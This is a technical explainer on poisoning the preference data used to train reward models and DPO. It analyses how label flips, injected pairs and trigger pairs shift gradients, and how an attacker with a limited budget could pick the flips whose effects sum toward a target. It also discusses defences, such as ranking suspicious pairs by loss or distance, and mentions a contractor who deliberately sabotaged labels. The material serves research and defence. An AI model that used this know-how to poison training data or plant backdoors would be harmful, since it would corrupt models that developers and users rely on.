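# Which poisoned preference pairs most affect a reward model

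## Reward models, preference pairs and how the data can be poisoned

A reward model assigns a single score to a response to a prompt. Developers of large language models train it on comparisons, in which a person or another AI system reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developers then use these scores to train the language model. Someone who alters a few of the comparisons can therefore change which responses score well, and through them what the language model tends to write. Security researchers call this preference poisoning. Some altered comparisons have a much larger effect than others, and understanding why would help defenders who have limited time to inspect the data.

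### How comparisons become a score

Reward models are part of a wider method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they let the language model write responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer process in which developers also train models on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. But Lambert still gives RLHF the main role in teaching style and preferences that are hard to write down as rules.

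Each training record is a preference pair, meaning a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The labels rank the responses but don't show how much they differ in quality.

The usual reward model is a language model with one small part added. The language model reads the prompt and the response and produces, at the last token, a vector h, its final-layer representation of the whole text. A linear score head turns that vector into the score:

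r = w·h + b

w is a vector of learned weights and b is a constant. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the standard design. Training adjusts both the score head and the language model beneath it, called the backbone.

A model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links scores to comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response as

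P(chosen over rejected) = e^(r_chosen) / (e^(r_chosen) + e^(r_rejected)) = σ(d)

where d = r_chosen − r_rejected is the reward gap and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap matters. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability as it was. So b drops out, and the gap is simply d = w·(h_chosen − h_rejected). The score head learns from a pair only through the difference between two vectors.

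Training looks for the weights that make the recorded labels most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the average Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(d), over all pairs. For a pair with a reward gap d of 2, the model gives the label a probability of 0.88, so the loss is 0.13. The prediction error, 1 − σ(d), is the probability the model gives to the opposite label, which is 0.12 for this pair.

| Reward gap d | Probability of the label, σ(d) | Loss, −log σ(d) | Prediction error, 1 − σ(d) |
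|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

The bottom row also shows what happens when someone swaps the first pair's label after a model has learned it. The gap changes sign and the loss rises from 0.13 to 2.13. Practitioners usually make a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting, so a given pair tends to update the model directly only once.

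### From the score to the language model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the last stage works for ChatGPT. The company gives the language model a prompt, rates the model's responses, and updates it to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less so. OpenAI combines several reward signals with different weights, so one reward model may supply only part of the rating.

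In the textbook objective, one of several that *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out, the language model maximizes its average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far its output probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy. This penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Some researchers use a simpler procedure, best-of-N sampling. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues drew 32 responses to each prompt, fine-tuned the language model on the ones that the reward model scored highest for each prompt, and ran this cycle three times.

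Direct preference optimization, or DPO, leaves out the reward model altogether, and many of the experiments on poisoning attack DPO. It starts from the objective with the KL penalty. For any reward function that objective has a known best policy ("policy" being the usual word for the language model under training), and one can solve the relation backwards, as *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) explains, to write the reward in terms of the policy. The result is β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt x and cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference copy's. Put into the Bradley-Terry loss, this gives

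−log σ( β·[ log(π(y_chosen|x)/π_ref(y_chosen|x)) − log(π(y_rejected|x)/π_ref(y_rejected|x)) ] )

This is the same logistic curve with a different quantity inside it. A finding about DPO therefore carries over to reward models if it depends on the shape of the loss, but less surely if the score head matters, because DPO does not have one. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses the closest match to a reward model, a log-linear policy. In such a policy, the difference between two log-probabilities is a weight vector times a difference of fixed feature vectors, much like w·(h_chosen − h_rejected) with a frozen backbone.

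### Who can alter the data

Paid annotators are the obvious candidates for poisoning preference data. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that contractors rate and critique ChatGPT's responses, and that a project can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document. One contractor, who has worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output to sabotage the training. Because hundreds of others also rate, the contractor was "not sure how much of a difference it actually makes". That doubt seems fair for bad labels scattered over whatever pairs happen to come up, but less so for an attacker who can choose the pairs.

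Outsiders can also poison the data by signing up as annotators on crowdwork platforms, bribing regular annotators, creating fake accounts, or using malware to submit answers from someone else's device (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*).

Ordinary users also supply preference data. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal, and withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter people. OpenAI thinks the votes probably contributed. This was not an attack, but it confirms that votes from the public can be used to train a widely used model. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) study a user who deliberately exploits such voting. The attacker chooses the prompt and the vote, but the model always generates the response.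 They also write that providers are comfortable with such data because they assume that any one user, among so many, should have very little effect.

People who publish datasets can also poison them. Hiring annotators is expensive, and Baumgärtner and colleagues note that developers commonly train on public preference data instead. One of the two datasets the researchers poisoned, Stanford Human Preferences, takes its labels from upvotes and downvotes on Reddit. Some public datasets merge others, so a poisoned pair in one source can end up in the training data of developers who never looked at that source. Xie and colleagues, for example, trained some of their reward models on 80,000 pairs sampled from Unified-Feedback, which merges several open datasets. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) notes that both open and closed feedback datasets typically come from users "in the wild".

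Preference labels are hard to check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable annotators may disagree. A labeller may also reward a confident answer that is wrong. Wu and colleagues conclude that even manual screening cannot reliably identify poisoned labels, because any one of them may be an honest but unusual opinion. The data also contains honest mistakes, which *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) treats as random noise, a separate problem from attack. Random errors partly cancel out because they have no common aim, whereas an attacker's changes can all serve the same goal.

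Concern about poisoned preference data predates ChatGPT. In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) built an open database of video comparisons for training recommendation systems, and planned from the start for attackers with many fake accounts. They checked contributors' email domains and fitted the scores with a variant of the Bradley-Terry model that limits each contributor's influence.

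### What attackers change, and what they want

The three kinds of tampering differ in how much of a pair the attacker controls. A label flip swaps chosen and rejected in a pair that is already in the dataset. The attacker cannot change the text, so this attack fits what a dishonest annotator or someone with a compromised account could do. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* stresses that the attacker is limited to existing comparisons, and that choosing which ones to flip is itself a hard problem.

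An injected pair is a new one that the attacker adds, so the attacker can write both responses and choose the label. Baumgärtner and colleagues built three kinds of injected pair to make a language model mention a certain company or group in a certain tone. In the first, a response with the wanted mention is preferred to one that the original annotators had rejected. In the second, it is preferred to a response that mentions the same name in the opposite tone. In the third, the originally rejected response is preferred to the one with the opposite tone. The user in *LLM Hypnosis* falls between flipping and injecting, because they control the prompt and the label but influence the text of the responses only indirectly.

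A trigger pair contains a feature chosen by the attacker, usually in the prompt, and a label that marks the response with the unwanted behaviour as preferred. Most trigger pairs are also injected pairs, but they deserve separate treatment because the rest of the dataset may contain nothing like the trigger, and so no pairs that counteract them.

Attackers' goals also vary. Wu and colleagues study promotion and demotion, in which the attacker wants certain outcomes, such as a product, a political claim or a style of answer, to score higher or lower. In a 2025 taxonomy that covers poisoning of machine learning in general, the US standards agency NIST uses the term "availability" poisoning for attacks meant to make a model worse at everything. NIST notes that doing this by flipping labels may take a large share of the data, and that developers can usually detect the attack from ordinary performance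 measures. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, so ordinary tests can miss it because their inputs lack the trigger.

The NIST document uses "label flipping" more broadly, to include adding new examples with wrong labels. The distinction between flipping existing labels and injecting new pairs matters for leverage, because an attacker who flips labels can only choose from the vector differences already in the dataset, while one who injects pairs can create new ones, within the limits of what text can produce.

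### Budget and leverage

An attacker's budget is the number of pairs that the attacker can alter or add. Wu and colleagues cap the number of flipped labels at B and tie this cap to practical limits, such as how many fake accounts an attacker can run or annotators they can pay. The budget can also be expressed as a share of the dataset. Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 pairs to the roughly 349,000 in Stanford Human Preferences, a poison ratio of 1%, and 2,000 pairs to a second dataset of 44,000, a ratio of 4.6%. Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the absolute number of malicious examples matters more than their proportion. If so, a bigger dataset offers less protection than one would hope. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) instead fixes the reward model that the attacker wants and looks for the fewest flips that produce it.

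Leverage is how far one poisoned pair, the unit of the attacker's budget, moves the trained model toward the attacker's goal. Researchers measure at least three quantities that could be called leverage.

**Size of one update.** When training reaches a pair, it computes a gradient, the direction and amount by which to change each weight. The gradient's length measures how strongly the pair affects the weights at that step. Xie and colleagues use this measure and show that it depends on the prediction error and on the distance between the two responses' vectors. It takes little compute but describes only one step. The pair's effect changes as the model learns, and other pairs may undo it a few steps later.

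The **change in the trained parameters** is the difference between the weights after training with the poisoned pair and the weights after training without it. It includes the poisoned pair's indirect effect through the updates from the other pairs. Measuring it directly requires a second training run for every pair of interest, so people use approximations.

One measure of a poisoned pair's effect is the change in the outcome the attacker cares about. That outcome might be the reward gap between a promoted response and its rival, or the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

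A poisoned pair can change a reward model's parameters a lot without producing the outcome the attacker wants. Suppose that training changes only the score head and that the attacker wants response A to outscore response B. The gap between their scores is w·(h_A − h_B). Let h_A − h_B be (0, 1). Poisoned pair P shifts w by (3, 0), which leaves the gap unchanged. Poisoned pair Q shifts w by (0, 0.5), which widens the gap by 0.5, although P changes the parameters six times as much. The leverage that matters to an attacker or a defender is the change in outcome. The size of the update and the change in the parameters are easier to obtain and can stand in for it, but they mislead when a pair pushes hard in a direction that doesn't help the attacker.

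Baumgärtner and colleagues test their attack on both the reward model and the finished language model. For the reward model, they count how often it scores the response the attacker wants above the one people originally preferred. For the language model, they count how often its answers include the mention the attacker wants. The two results can differ because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the language model already produces sometimes. A reward model may score some kind of text very highly without affecting a language model that never writes it.

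## How large an update one pair causes

The length of one pair's gradient is the prediction error multiplied by how sensitive the reward gap is to changes in the model's weights. That sensitivity depends largely on the distance between the two responses' vectors, so two poisoned labels that are equally wrong can cause updates of very different sizes.

### Where the two factors come from

The loss for one pair is −log σ(d), so the model's weights affect it only through the reward gap d. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(d)), which is minus the prediction error. Widening the gap lowers the loss, and does so fastest when the error is large. The chain rule then multiplies this slope by ∇d, the gradient of the gap with respect to the weights:

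∇L = −(1 − σ(d)) · ∇d

Taking lengths on both sides gives

‖∇L‖ = (1 − σ(d)) · ‖∇d‖

The second factor, ‖∇d‖, is the sensitivity, which measures how quickly the gap changes when the weights move in the direction that changes it fastest. This equation holds exactly for a reward model of any architecture with a Bradley-Terry loss. DPO's gradient has the same error term, and *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that this term gives a wrong label more weight when the model has correctly learned to favour the other response, because the error is then large.

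For the score head, the sensitivity is simple. The gap is d = w·(h_chosen − h_rejected), so its gradient with respect to w is just the difference between the two vectors:

‖∇_w L‖ = (1 − σ(d)) · ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖

The sensitivity of the score head is therefore exactly the representation distance.

The backbone is harder, because changing its weights moves both vectors. Let J_chosen and J_rejected be the Jacobians, the matrices that describe how each vector responds to small changes in the backbone's weights. The gradient of the gap is then (J_chosen − J_rejected)ᵀw, in which the distance does not appear. Xie and colleagues bring it in through a smoothness assumption: the difference between the two Jacobians is at most a constant L times the distance between the two vectors. With that assumption, the gradient for the whole model satisfies

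‖∇L‖ ≤ (1 − σ(d)) · k · ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖, where k = √(1 + L²‖w‖²)

The score head also sets a minimum, since adding the backbone's part can only make the whole gradient longer. The full length is therefore between 1 and k times the product of error and distance. The derivation gives no value for L, so it does not establish how wide that range is. If k were 50, two pairs with the same error and distance could differ up to fiftyfold in their effect on the whole model. The upper bound also cannot show that a large distance causes a large update to the backbone.

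The smoothness assumption can also fail. Two quite different texts may have nearly the same final vector, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that their Jacobians are similar. If the Jacobians differ, the pair would barely change the score head but could change the backbone a good deal.

The case for using distance as a stand-in for full sensitivity is therefore empirical. Xie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the two for gemma-2b-it, a small open model from Google. For Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.68 at the start of reward training, which means that distance accounted for a little under half of the variation in sensitivity. It rose to 0.93 after some initial training. Ranking suspicious pairs by distance would therefore work better with vectors from a partly trained reward model than with vectors from the original language model.

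### Distance in real preference data

To separate the two factors, Xie and colleagues sorted preference pairs into bins with nearly equal reward gaps, and so nearly equal prediction errors. Within each bin, gradients were larger for pairs whose responses were farther apart.

They also compared the four categories of RewardBench (Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning), a standard test set for reward models. Reasoning pairs had the smallest average gradients and the smallest distances. Distances were much larger for Safety and Chat pairs. This comparison agrees with the first, but it doesn't hold the error constant, so it can't show by itself that distance was responsible. RewardBench is a test set, so these are the gradients its pairs would produce in training.

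The texts show why the categories differ. In a typical safety pair, one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, so they share little wording. In one Reasoning pair, two programs for finding a number's largest prime factor differ by a single letter, which makes one of them wrong. The model trained with the ordinary loss ranked that pair incorrectly. Pairs like this motivated NormBT, which divides each pair's loss weight by its distance.

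These results suggest that a wrong label on a safety pair usually causes a larger immediate update than an equally surprising wrong label on a coding pair. This is an inference, because the researchers measured gradients only on unpoisoned data.

### A worked example

The table compares two poisoned pairs and an honest one. The poisoned pairs' labels contradict what the model has learned, and both pairs have a reward gap of −3 and therefore a prediction error of 0.95. The responses' vectors are 10 apart in one poisoned pair and 0.5 apart in the other. The model already ranks the honest pair correctly, with a gap of 3.

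| Pair | Reward gap d | Prediction error | Representation distance | Length of score-head gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, far apart | −3 | 0.95 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Poisoned, close together | −3 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Honest, far apart | 3 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.47 |

The far-apart poisoned pair causes an update 20 times as large as the close poisoned pair does. The honest pair causes about as large an update as the close pair, even though the model's prediction nearly matches the label on the honest pair and strongly contradicts the attacker's label on the close one.

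The two pairs differ even more in how much a step changes their own reward gaps. If only the score head learns, by plain gradient descent, one step raises a pair's gap by the learning rate times the error times the *square* of the distance. At a learning rate of 0.01, the far-apart pair's gap rises by 0.95 and the close pair's by 0.0024. If training used each pair alone repeatedly, the far-apart pair's gap would pass zero after 4 steps and the close pair's after about 1,600.

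But by then the close pair would have moved the weights further. To raise a gap by 3, the score head's weight vector must move by at least 0.3 for the far-apart pair and 6 for the close one, which is 3 divided by the distance in each case. A far-apart pair has the larger effect per update, but a close pair can have the larger total effect if training continues until the model fits it. So ranking pairs by the size of one update is most useful when training makes only one pass over the data.

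### How the prediction error changes during training

A new score head usually gives all responses similar scores, so at first the reward gaps are near zero and every pair has an error of about 0.5. At this point, flipping a pair's label reverses the direction of its update but doesn't change its size, so honest and poisoned pairs differ in update size only when the distance between their two responses differs.

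As the model learns, pairs that fit the general pattern get positive gaps, and their errors shrink towards 0. A pair whose label goes against the pattern gets a negative gap, and its error rises towards 1. The error stays high until the model either fits that pair or changes the pattern. Flipping a well-learned pair with a gap of 3 raises its error from 0.05 to 0.95. But the flip shift, the difference between the gradients before and after the flip, has the same length at every gap.

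*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) derives a similar result for process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Suppose that a model with the correct weights gives a step a probability q of being right, and that someone flips a share η of the labels at random. The expected squared length of the gradient is then

((1 − 4η) · q(1 − q) + η) · ‖φ‖²

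where φ is the step's feature vector. If q is 0.5, flipping labels makes no difference to this quantity. If q is 0.95, flipping a fifth of them raises the factor in front of ‖φ‖² from 0.048 to 0.21, more than four times as much. Wrong labels add most to the gradients where the model has good reason to be confident.

Researchers had seen this pattern in image classification before anyone studied it in reward models. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a network on pictures after flipping 40% of the labels at random. The network first learned to predict the true classes, even for many of the mislabelled pictures, and later memorized the wrong labels. They also proved that this happens in a linear classifier separating two clusters of points when the data has nearly as many dimensions as examples. Early on, all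 examples have similar errors, so the correctly labelled majority determines the direction of learning. The errors on correctly labelled examples then shrink while the errors on mislabelled ones grow, until the wrong labels dominate the gradient and the classifier starts to fit them.

Small networks in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) followed the same course. With 20% of labels corrupted, the networks predicted the true label for 96% of the corrupted examples after 5 epochs (passes over the data). With 80% corrupted, they still did so for 83%. Accuracy on clean test data peaked by epoch 6, before memorization began around epochs 10 to 12. Memorization was half complete by epochs 18 to 23.

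Models don't always learn correct labels first. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models trained on arithmetic tasks fitted the wrong labels before the correct ones, and the gap in speed was larger when wrong labels were rarer. Each training step used the entire dataset, and the paper's explanation is that wrong labels can receive a stronger signal per example. Arithmetic may also lack the easily learned patterns that give correct labels a head start in pictures. Preference data has such patterns, and length is a well-known one, so it probably resembles pictures more than arithmetic in this respect.

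Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, tested the idea directly on preference data. They flipped 40% of the labels at random, trained an ordinary reward model and examined the 40% of pairs with the highest loss. Of these, 78% were flipped pairs, compared with the 40% expected by chance. Since the prediction error equals 1 − e^(−loss), pairs with higher loss also have larger errors, so the flipped pairs were concentrated among those with the largest errors.

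The other 22% of pairs still had their original labels. Some original labels in public datasets look wrong, too. In one high-loss pair from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgments from Anthropic, the chosen response helps with a burglary and the rejected one avoids doing so. So a large error is a reason to inspect a pair, but it doesn't prove that someone poisoned it.

Separating good from bad labels is harder when people's preferences are close to even. Liang and colleagues prove this for DPO. If 30% of labels are wrong and people prefer the better response only 60% of the time, the model's probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values to guarantee that a correctly labelled pair has a lower loss than a flipped one. Few models will be that accurate halfway through training. Zhang and colleagues' success shows that loss can still help separate good from bad labels without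 this guarantee.

Both works consider random flips, but an attacker may choose poisoned pairs that share a feature. The model could then learn that feature from the first few pairs, which would reduce its error on the rest before it trained on them. The later pairs would cause smaller updates than unrelated wrong labels would, even though the attack was working.

### One pass or several

Xie and colleagues made the usual single pass over their 80,000 pairs in batches of 256, or about 313 updates. In such a run, a pair's effect depends on the model's error on it when training reaches it. Momentum carries part of each gradient into later steps, so the pair also contributes to updates after its own batch.

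Timing therefore matters in two opposing ways. Early in the run, a poisoned pair has an error of only about 0.5. Later its error may be close to 1, and wrong labels may dominate the gradients, but by then the learning rate has fallen. Xie and colleagues used a cosine schedule, under which the learning rate nine-tenths of the way through is less than 3% of its peak. Even with twice the error, a pair that arrives then moves the weights far less than an early pair at the same distance.

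In the same experiments, the average distance also shifted considerably as the backbone learned, and distances still varied widely between pairs. A distance measured before training is therefore only an estimate of the distance when the model trains on that pair.

Each additional epoch lets a contradictory pair update the model again. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an extreme example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. That single comparison has a 27% chance of favoring the third option. If it does, no other data contradicts it, so raising the third option's score relative to the first always lowers the loss. Training to convergence would then put the third option above the first by an infinite margin. An attacker could create such a comparison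 deliberately.

The outcome is different when the dataset contains many similar comparisons with the correct label. Suppose that 100 pairs are effectively identical and an attacker flips 20 of them. The model cannot fit both labels, so it settles on a probability of 0.8 for the majority's choice. Each flipped pair then has an error of 0.8 and each unflipped pair an error of 0.2, so the two groups' opposing effects cancel (20 × 0.8 = 80 × 0.2). The flipped pairs keep their large errors but no longer move the model.

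Reward models are usually trained for a single epoch, which ends well before convergence. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) found that validation accuracy was best after one epoch on both of its human preference datasets. After three epochs, it had fallen from 65% to 63% on one and from 72% to 69% on the other. Training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, a sign that the models had memorized pairs from the previous one.

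The average gradient became longer when the loss fell. Lower loss means smaller errors overall, so something else must have lengthened the gradient. The sensitivities may have grown, or the remaining errors may have been concentrated in a few pairs with large gradients. The published curves don't distinguish between these explanations.

Verhoeven and colleagues also measured which pairs the models memorized. They trained models on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset, then compared the probability that models gave to a pair's label with and without that pair in their training data. Models tended to memorize pairs that broke a shortcut, such as those in which people preferred a shorter, simpler response. That fits the account above, since a model that follows the general pattern has large errors on these pairs. But the models also memorized many pairs in which people had a strong preference.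 These should have been easy to predict, so prediction error alone doesn't readily explain why they were memorized. Distance might explain it if responses that people rate very differently also tend to have vectors that are far apart, but the study did not test this.

### Clipping and adaptive optimizers

Many training programs limit the length of the gradient to prevent sudden jumps. They usually average the gradients of all examples in a batch and shrink the average if it exceeds a threshold (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning*). This shrinks every pair's contribution by the same factor, so a pair that caused 20 times as large an update as another still does. A single pair is also unlikely to push the average over the threshold. In a batch of 256, the far-apart poisoned pair from the worked example adds at most 0.04 to the length of the averaged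 score-head gradient.

According to Ye and colleagues and *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022), Menon and colleagues (2020) found that this kind of clipping does not effectively counter wrong labels. Clipping can work differently when it acts on individual examples. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026), which estimates gradients without backpropagation, found that clipping affected mislabelled examples more often than others and made training more robust until about half the labels were wrong.

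Batch-level clipping does change the balance *between* batches, because it shrinks long batch gradients and leaves the others unchanged. This may be why it helped a little when Xie and colleagues tried it on unpoisoned data. Accuracy on Reasoning pairs rose from 75.4% to 78.0%, though some of that gain could be chance.

With adaptive optimizers such as Adam and AdamW, the size of an update depends less on the length of the gradient. These optimizers keep a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divide that weight's step by the square root of the average. Multiplying all gradients by ten therefore leaves the steps almost unchanged. Pairs in the same batch still contribute in proportion to their gradients, because the optimizer averages the batch's gradients before dividing. But a pair that acts on weights which usually receive small gradients can have a larger effect than its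 gradient's length suggests. Xie and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which does not rescale steps in this way, while Verhoeven and colleagues used AdamW. Neither group compared optimizers, so it is unclear how well a ranking of pairs by gradient length under one optimizer would hold under the other.

### Distance moved and direction

Gradient length measures how far one pair moves the model but not in which direction, so pair P in the earlier example could change the weights a lot without helping the attacker. If two poisoned pairs each have a score-head gradient of length 9.5, their combined gradient has length 19 when they point the same way and zero when they point in opposite directions. Xie and colleagues note that they analyse only magnitudes and suggest studying direction next. Length still limits the attacker's gain, because one plain gradient step on the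 score head can widen the score gap between a promoted response and its rival by at most the learning rate times the length of the poisoned pair's gradient times the distance between the two responses' vectors.

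## Which way a pair pushes, and which flips add up

When training changes only the score head, flipping a label changes the gradient by exactly the difference between the two responses' vectors, regardless of the model's current scores. Anyone with the data and the vectors can work out which way each flip would push before training starts. A targeted attack then requires choosing a few of these fixed difference vectors whose sum is close to a required vector. Long vectors are often useless for this, and how useful a flip is depends on which other flips are made.

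### What one flip changes

Let Δ = h_chosen − h_rejected under a pair's original label. As derived above, the pair's score-head gradient is −(1 − σ(d))·Δ. Training moves w against the gradient, so the pair moves w in the direction of Δ, which raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

A flip changes the sign of both the reward gap and the vector difference. The prediction error becomes 1 − σ(−d), which equals σ(d), and the gradient becomes +σ(d)·Δ. The new gradient minus the old one is

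σ(d)·Δ + (1 − σ(d))·Δ = Δ

The two prediction errors always add up to 1, so d drops out.

| Reward gap before the flip | Pull that the flip removes | Opposite pull that the flip adds | Flip shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 Δ | 0.95 Δ | Δ |
| 0 | 0.50 Δ | 0.50 Δ | Δ |
| −3 | 0.95 Δ | 0.05 Δ | Δ |

A flip removes an honest pair's pull and adds a pull in the opposite direction. Nearly all of the shift comes from the added pull if the model has learned the honest label well, and from the removal if the model's scores already contradict that label. The bottom row describes the end of a successful attack, when the model has learned the attacker's labels and the flips work mainly by keeping honest labels out of the data.

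In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai prove the identity for log-linear DPO, where the shift is β times the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. An appendix gives the version for linear rewards. The shift has the same length whichever response is labelled as chosen, so a defender can compute that length from data that may already contain flips. The Trim-K defence in the same researchers' *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* is based on this.

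### Injected pairs lose their pull

An injected pair adds a pull on the reward model without removing an existing one. This pull is proportional to the model's prediction error on the pair, so it weakens as the model's predictions move toward the attacker's label.

Suppose 1,000 clean pairs all have the same vector difference, of length 1, and every label favours the same kind of response. The attacker wants the model to prefer the other kind by a reward gap of 1. Without regularization, training settles where the pull from the honest labels balances the pull from the attacker's. At the gap the attacker wants, the error is 0.73 for a pair with an honest label and 0.27 for a pair with the attacker's label.

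An attacker who flips labels must flip 731 of the 1,000 for the flipped pairs to push about as hard as the 269 honest pairs that remain (269 × 0.73 ≈ 731 × 0.27). An attacker who injects reversed copies leaves all 1,000 honest pairs in place and needs about 2,718 copies to balance them, or 3.7 copies for every label the first attacker flips.

Injection has an advantage that the example hides, since it can create vector differences that no existing pair has.

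### When the whole network trains

For any differentiable reward model, the prediction error cancels, so a flip changes the gradient by ∇d = ∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected), the vector whose length is the sensitivity discussed above. This vector stays constant during training only if the reward is linear in the weights being trained.

In a full network, the score head's part of ∇d changes as the backbone learns, and the backbone's part depends on the weights of both the head and the backbone. A direction measured before training can therefore become outdated, as a distance can. Nobody seems to have measured how far these directions turn during a normal run of reward training, so it is hard to say how wrong the linear analysis is.

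An attacker could instead compute all the shifts at the weights they want the model to end up with. Yang, Xu and Lai give three reasons why this is much weaker than the linear result. First, every pair needs its own gradient computation through the network. Second, flips that make the total gradient zero at the target weights create only a stationary point there, and training may end somewhere else. Third, a small leftover gradient no longer guarantees that the trained weights are close to the target. Attacks on a separate reward model face a further obstacle, because the language model's final behaviour also depends on the reinforcement learning that follows.

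The results below are for linear rewards or log-linear policies. They apply most directly to a score head trained on a frozen backbone.

### A targeted attack as a sum of vectors

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular weights w†. Training on clean data would end elsewhere, so the clean loss has a non-zero gradient g† at w†. Each flip adds its fixed shift to that gradient. Training can end at w† only if the total gradient there is zero, so the shifts of the flipped pairs must add up to −g†. If the loss includes a penalty on the squared length of the weights, it has a single minimum, so meeting this condition is also enough to make training end at w†.

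If the sum misses −g† by a residual of length ε, the trained weights are within ε/m of w†, where m is a lower bound on the curvature of the poisoned loss. For example, if m = 0.5 and ε = 1, the weights are at most 2 away from w†. The penalty alone guarantees only that the curvature is at least λ, the penalty's strength. Because λ is usually small, the bound on the distance can be loose.

In a small example with two weights, the required shift is (0, 2) and three flips are available, with shifts (10, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1).

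| Flips chosen | Sum of shifts | Still missing | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (−10, 2) | 10.2 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1.4 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) and (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (−1, 0) | 1 |

The longest vector is at right angles to the required shift, so flipping that pair leaves the attacker further away than flipping nothing, even though a ranking by representation distance would put it first. The two short flips together supply the full 2 in the second coordinate but also add an unwanted 1 in the first, which leaves a residual of length 1. Flipping (0, 1) alone leaves a residual of the same length.

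If the data also contained a pair with shift (−1, 1), flipping it together with (1, 1) would give exactly (0, 2), because their sideways parts cancel. Neither pair is the best single flip, and a defender who scores pairs one at a time would miss the danger of flipping both.

Most attackers also have a looser goal than reaching one exact set of weights. Someone promoting one response over another cares only about the gap between the two scores, and many different weights give the same gap. If only the second coordinate matters to the attacker, then before any correction for curvature, the two short flips succeed and their leftover (−1, 0) is harmless, whereas (0, 1) alone gets only halfway. So a proof that no small set of flips can reach w† doesn't rule out a small set that produces the same behaviour through other weights.

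Even with a fixed target, deciding whether any set of flips comes close enough to it is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The number of possible sets doubles with each added pair, reaching about 10¹⁵ at 50 pairs.

### How few flips could be enough

A sum of K vectors can't be longer than K times the longest of them. If the longest available flip shift has length B, a successful attack therefore needs at least

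(‖g†‖ − ε) / B

flips. Yang, Xu and Lai assume that no feature vector is longer than 1. Two such vectors differ by at most 2, so B is at most 2β and the minimum becomes (‖g†‖ − ε)/(2β). If ‖g†‖ is 40, β is 0.1 and the attacker needs an exact match, the minimum is 200 flips.

A smaller β weakens each flip, but it protects DPO less than you would expect from the formula, because the clean pairs' contribution to g† contains the same factor β. That contribution therefore shrinks too, and only the penalty's contribution keeps its size.

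The bound treats every flip as being as long as the longest one and pointing exactly in the target direction. In the small example, it gives a minimum of one flip because 2/10 rounds up to 1, but no set of the three flips reaches the target exactly.

The researchers also give two conditions, either of which rules out every attack with K flips. One uses the spectral norm of V, the matrix whose columns are all the flip shifts. The spectral norm, ‖V‖, is the greatest length that V can give to a vector of length 1. A choice of K flips corresponds to a vector of zeros and ones with length √K, so the attack is impossible if

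‖g†‖ − ε > √K · ‖V‖

This works well when the shifts point in many different directions, and badly when a large dataset contains many that point the same way. With 400 parallel shifts of length 1, the spectral norm is 20. The condition then limits the total shift from ten flips only to 63, although ten vectors of length 1 can add up to at most 10.

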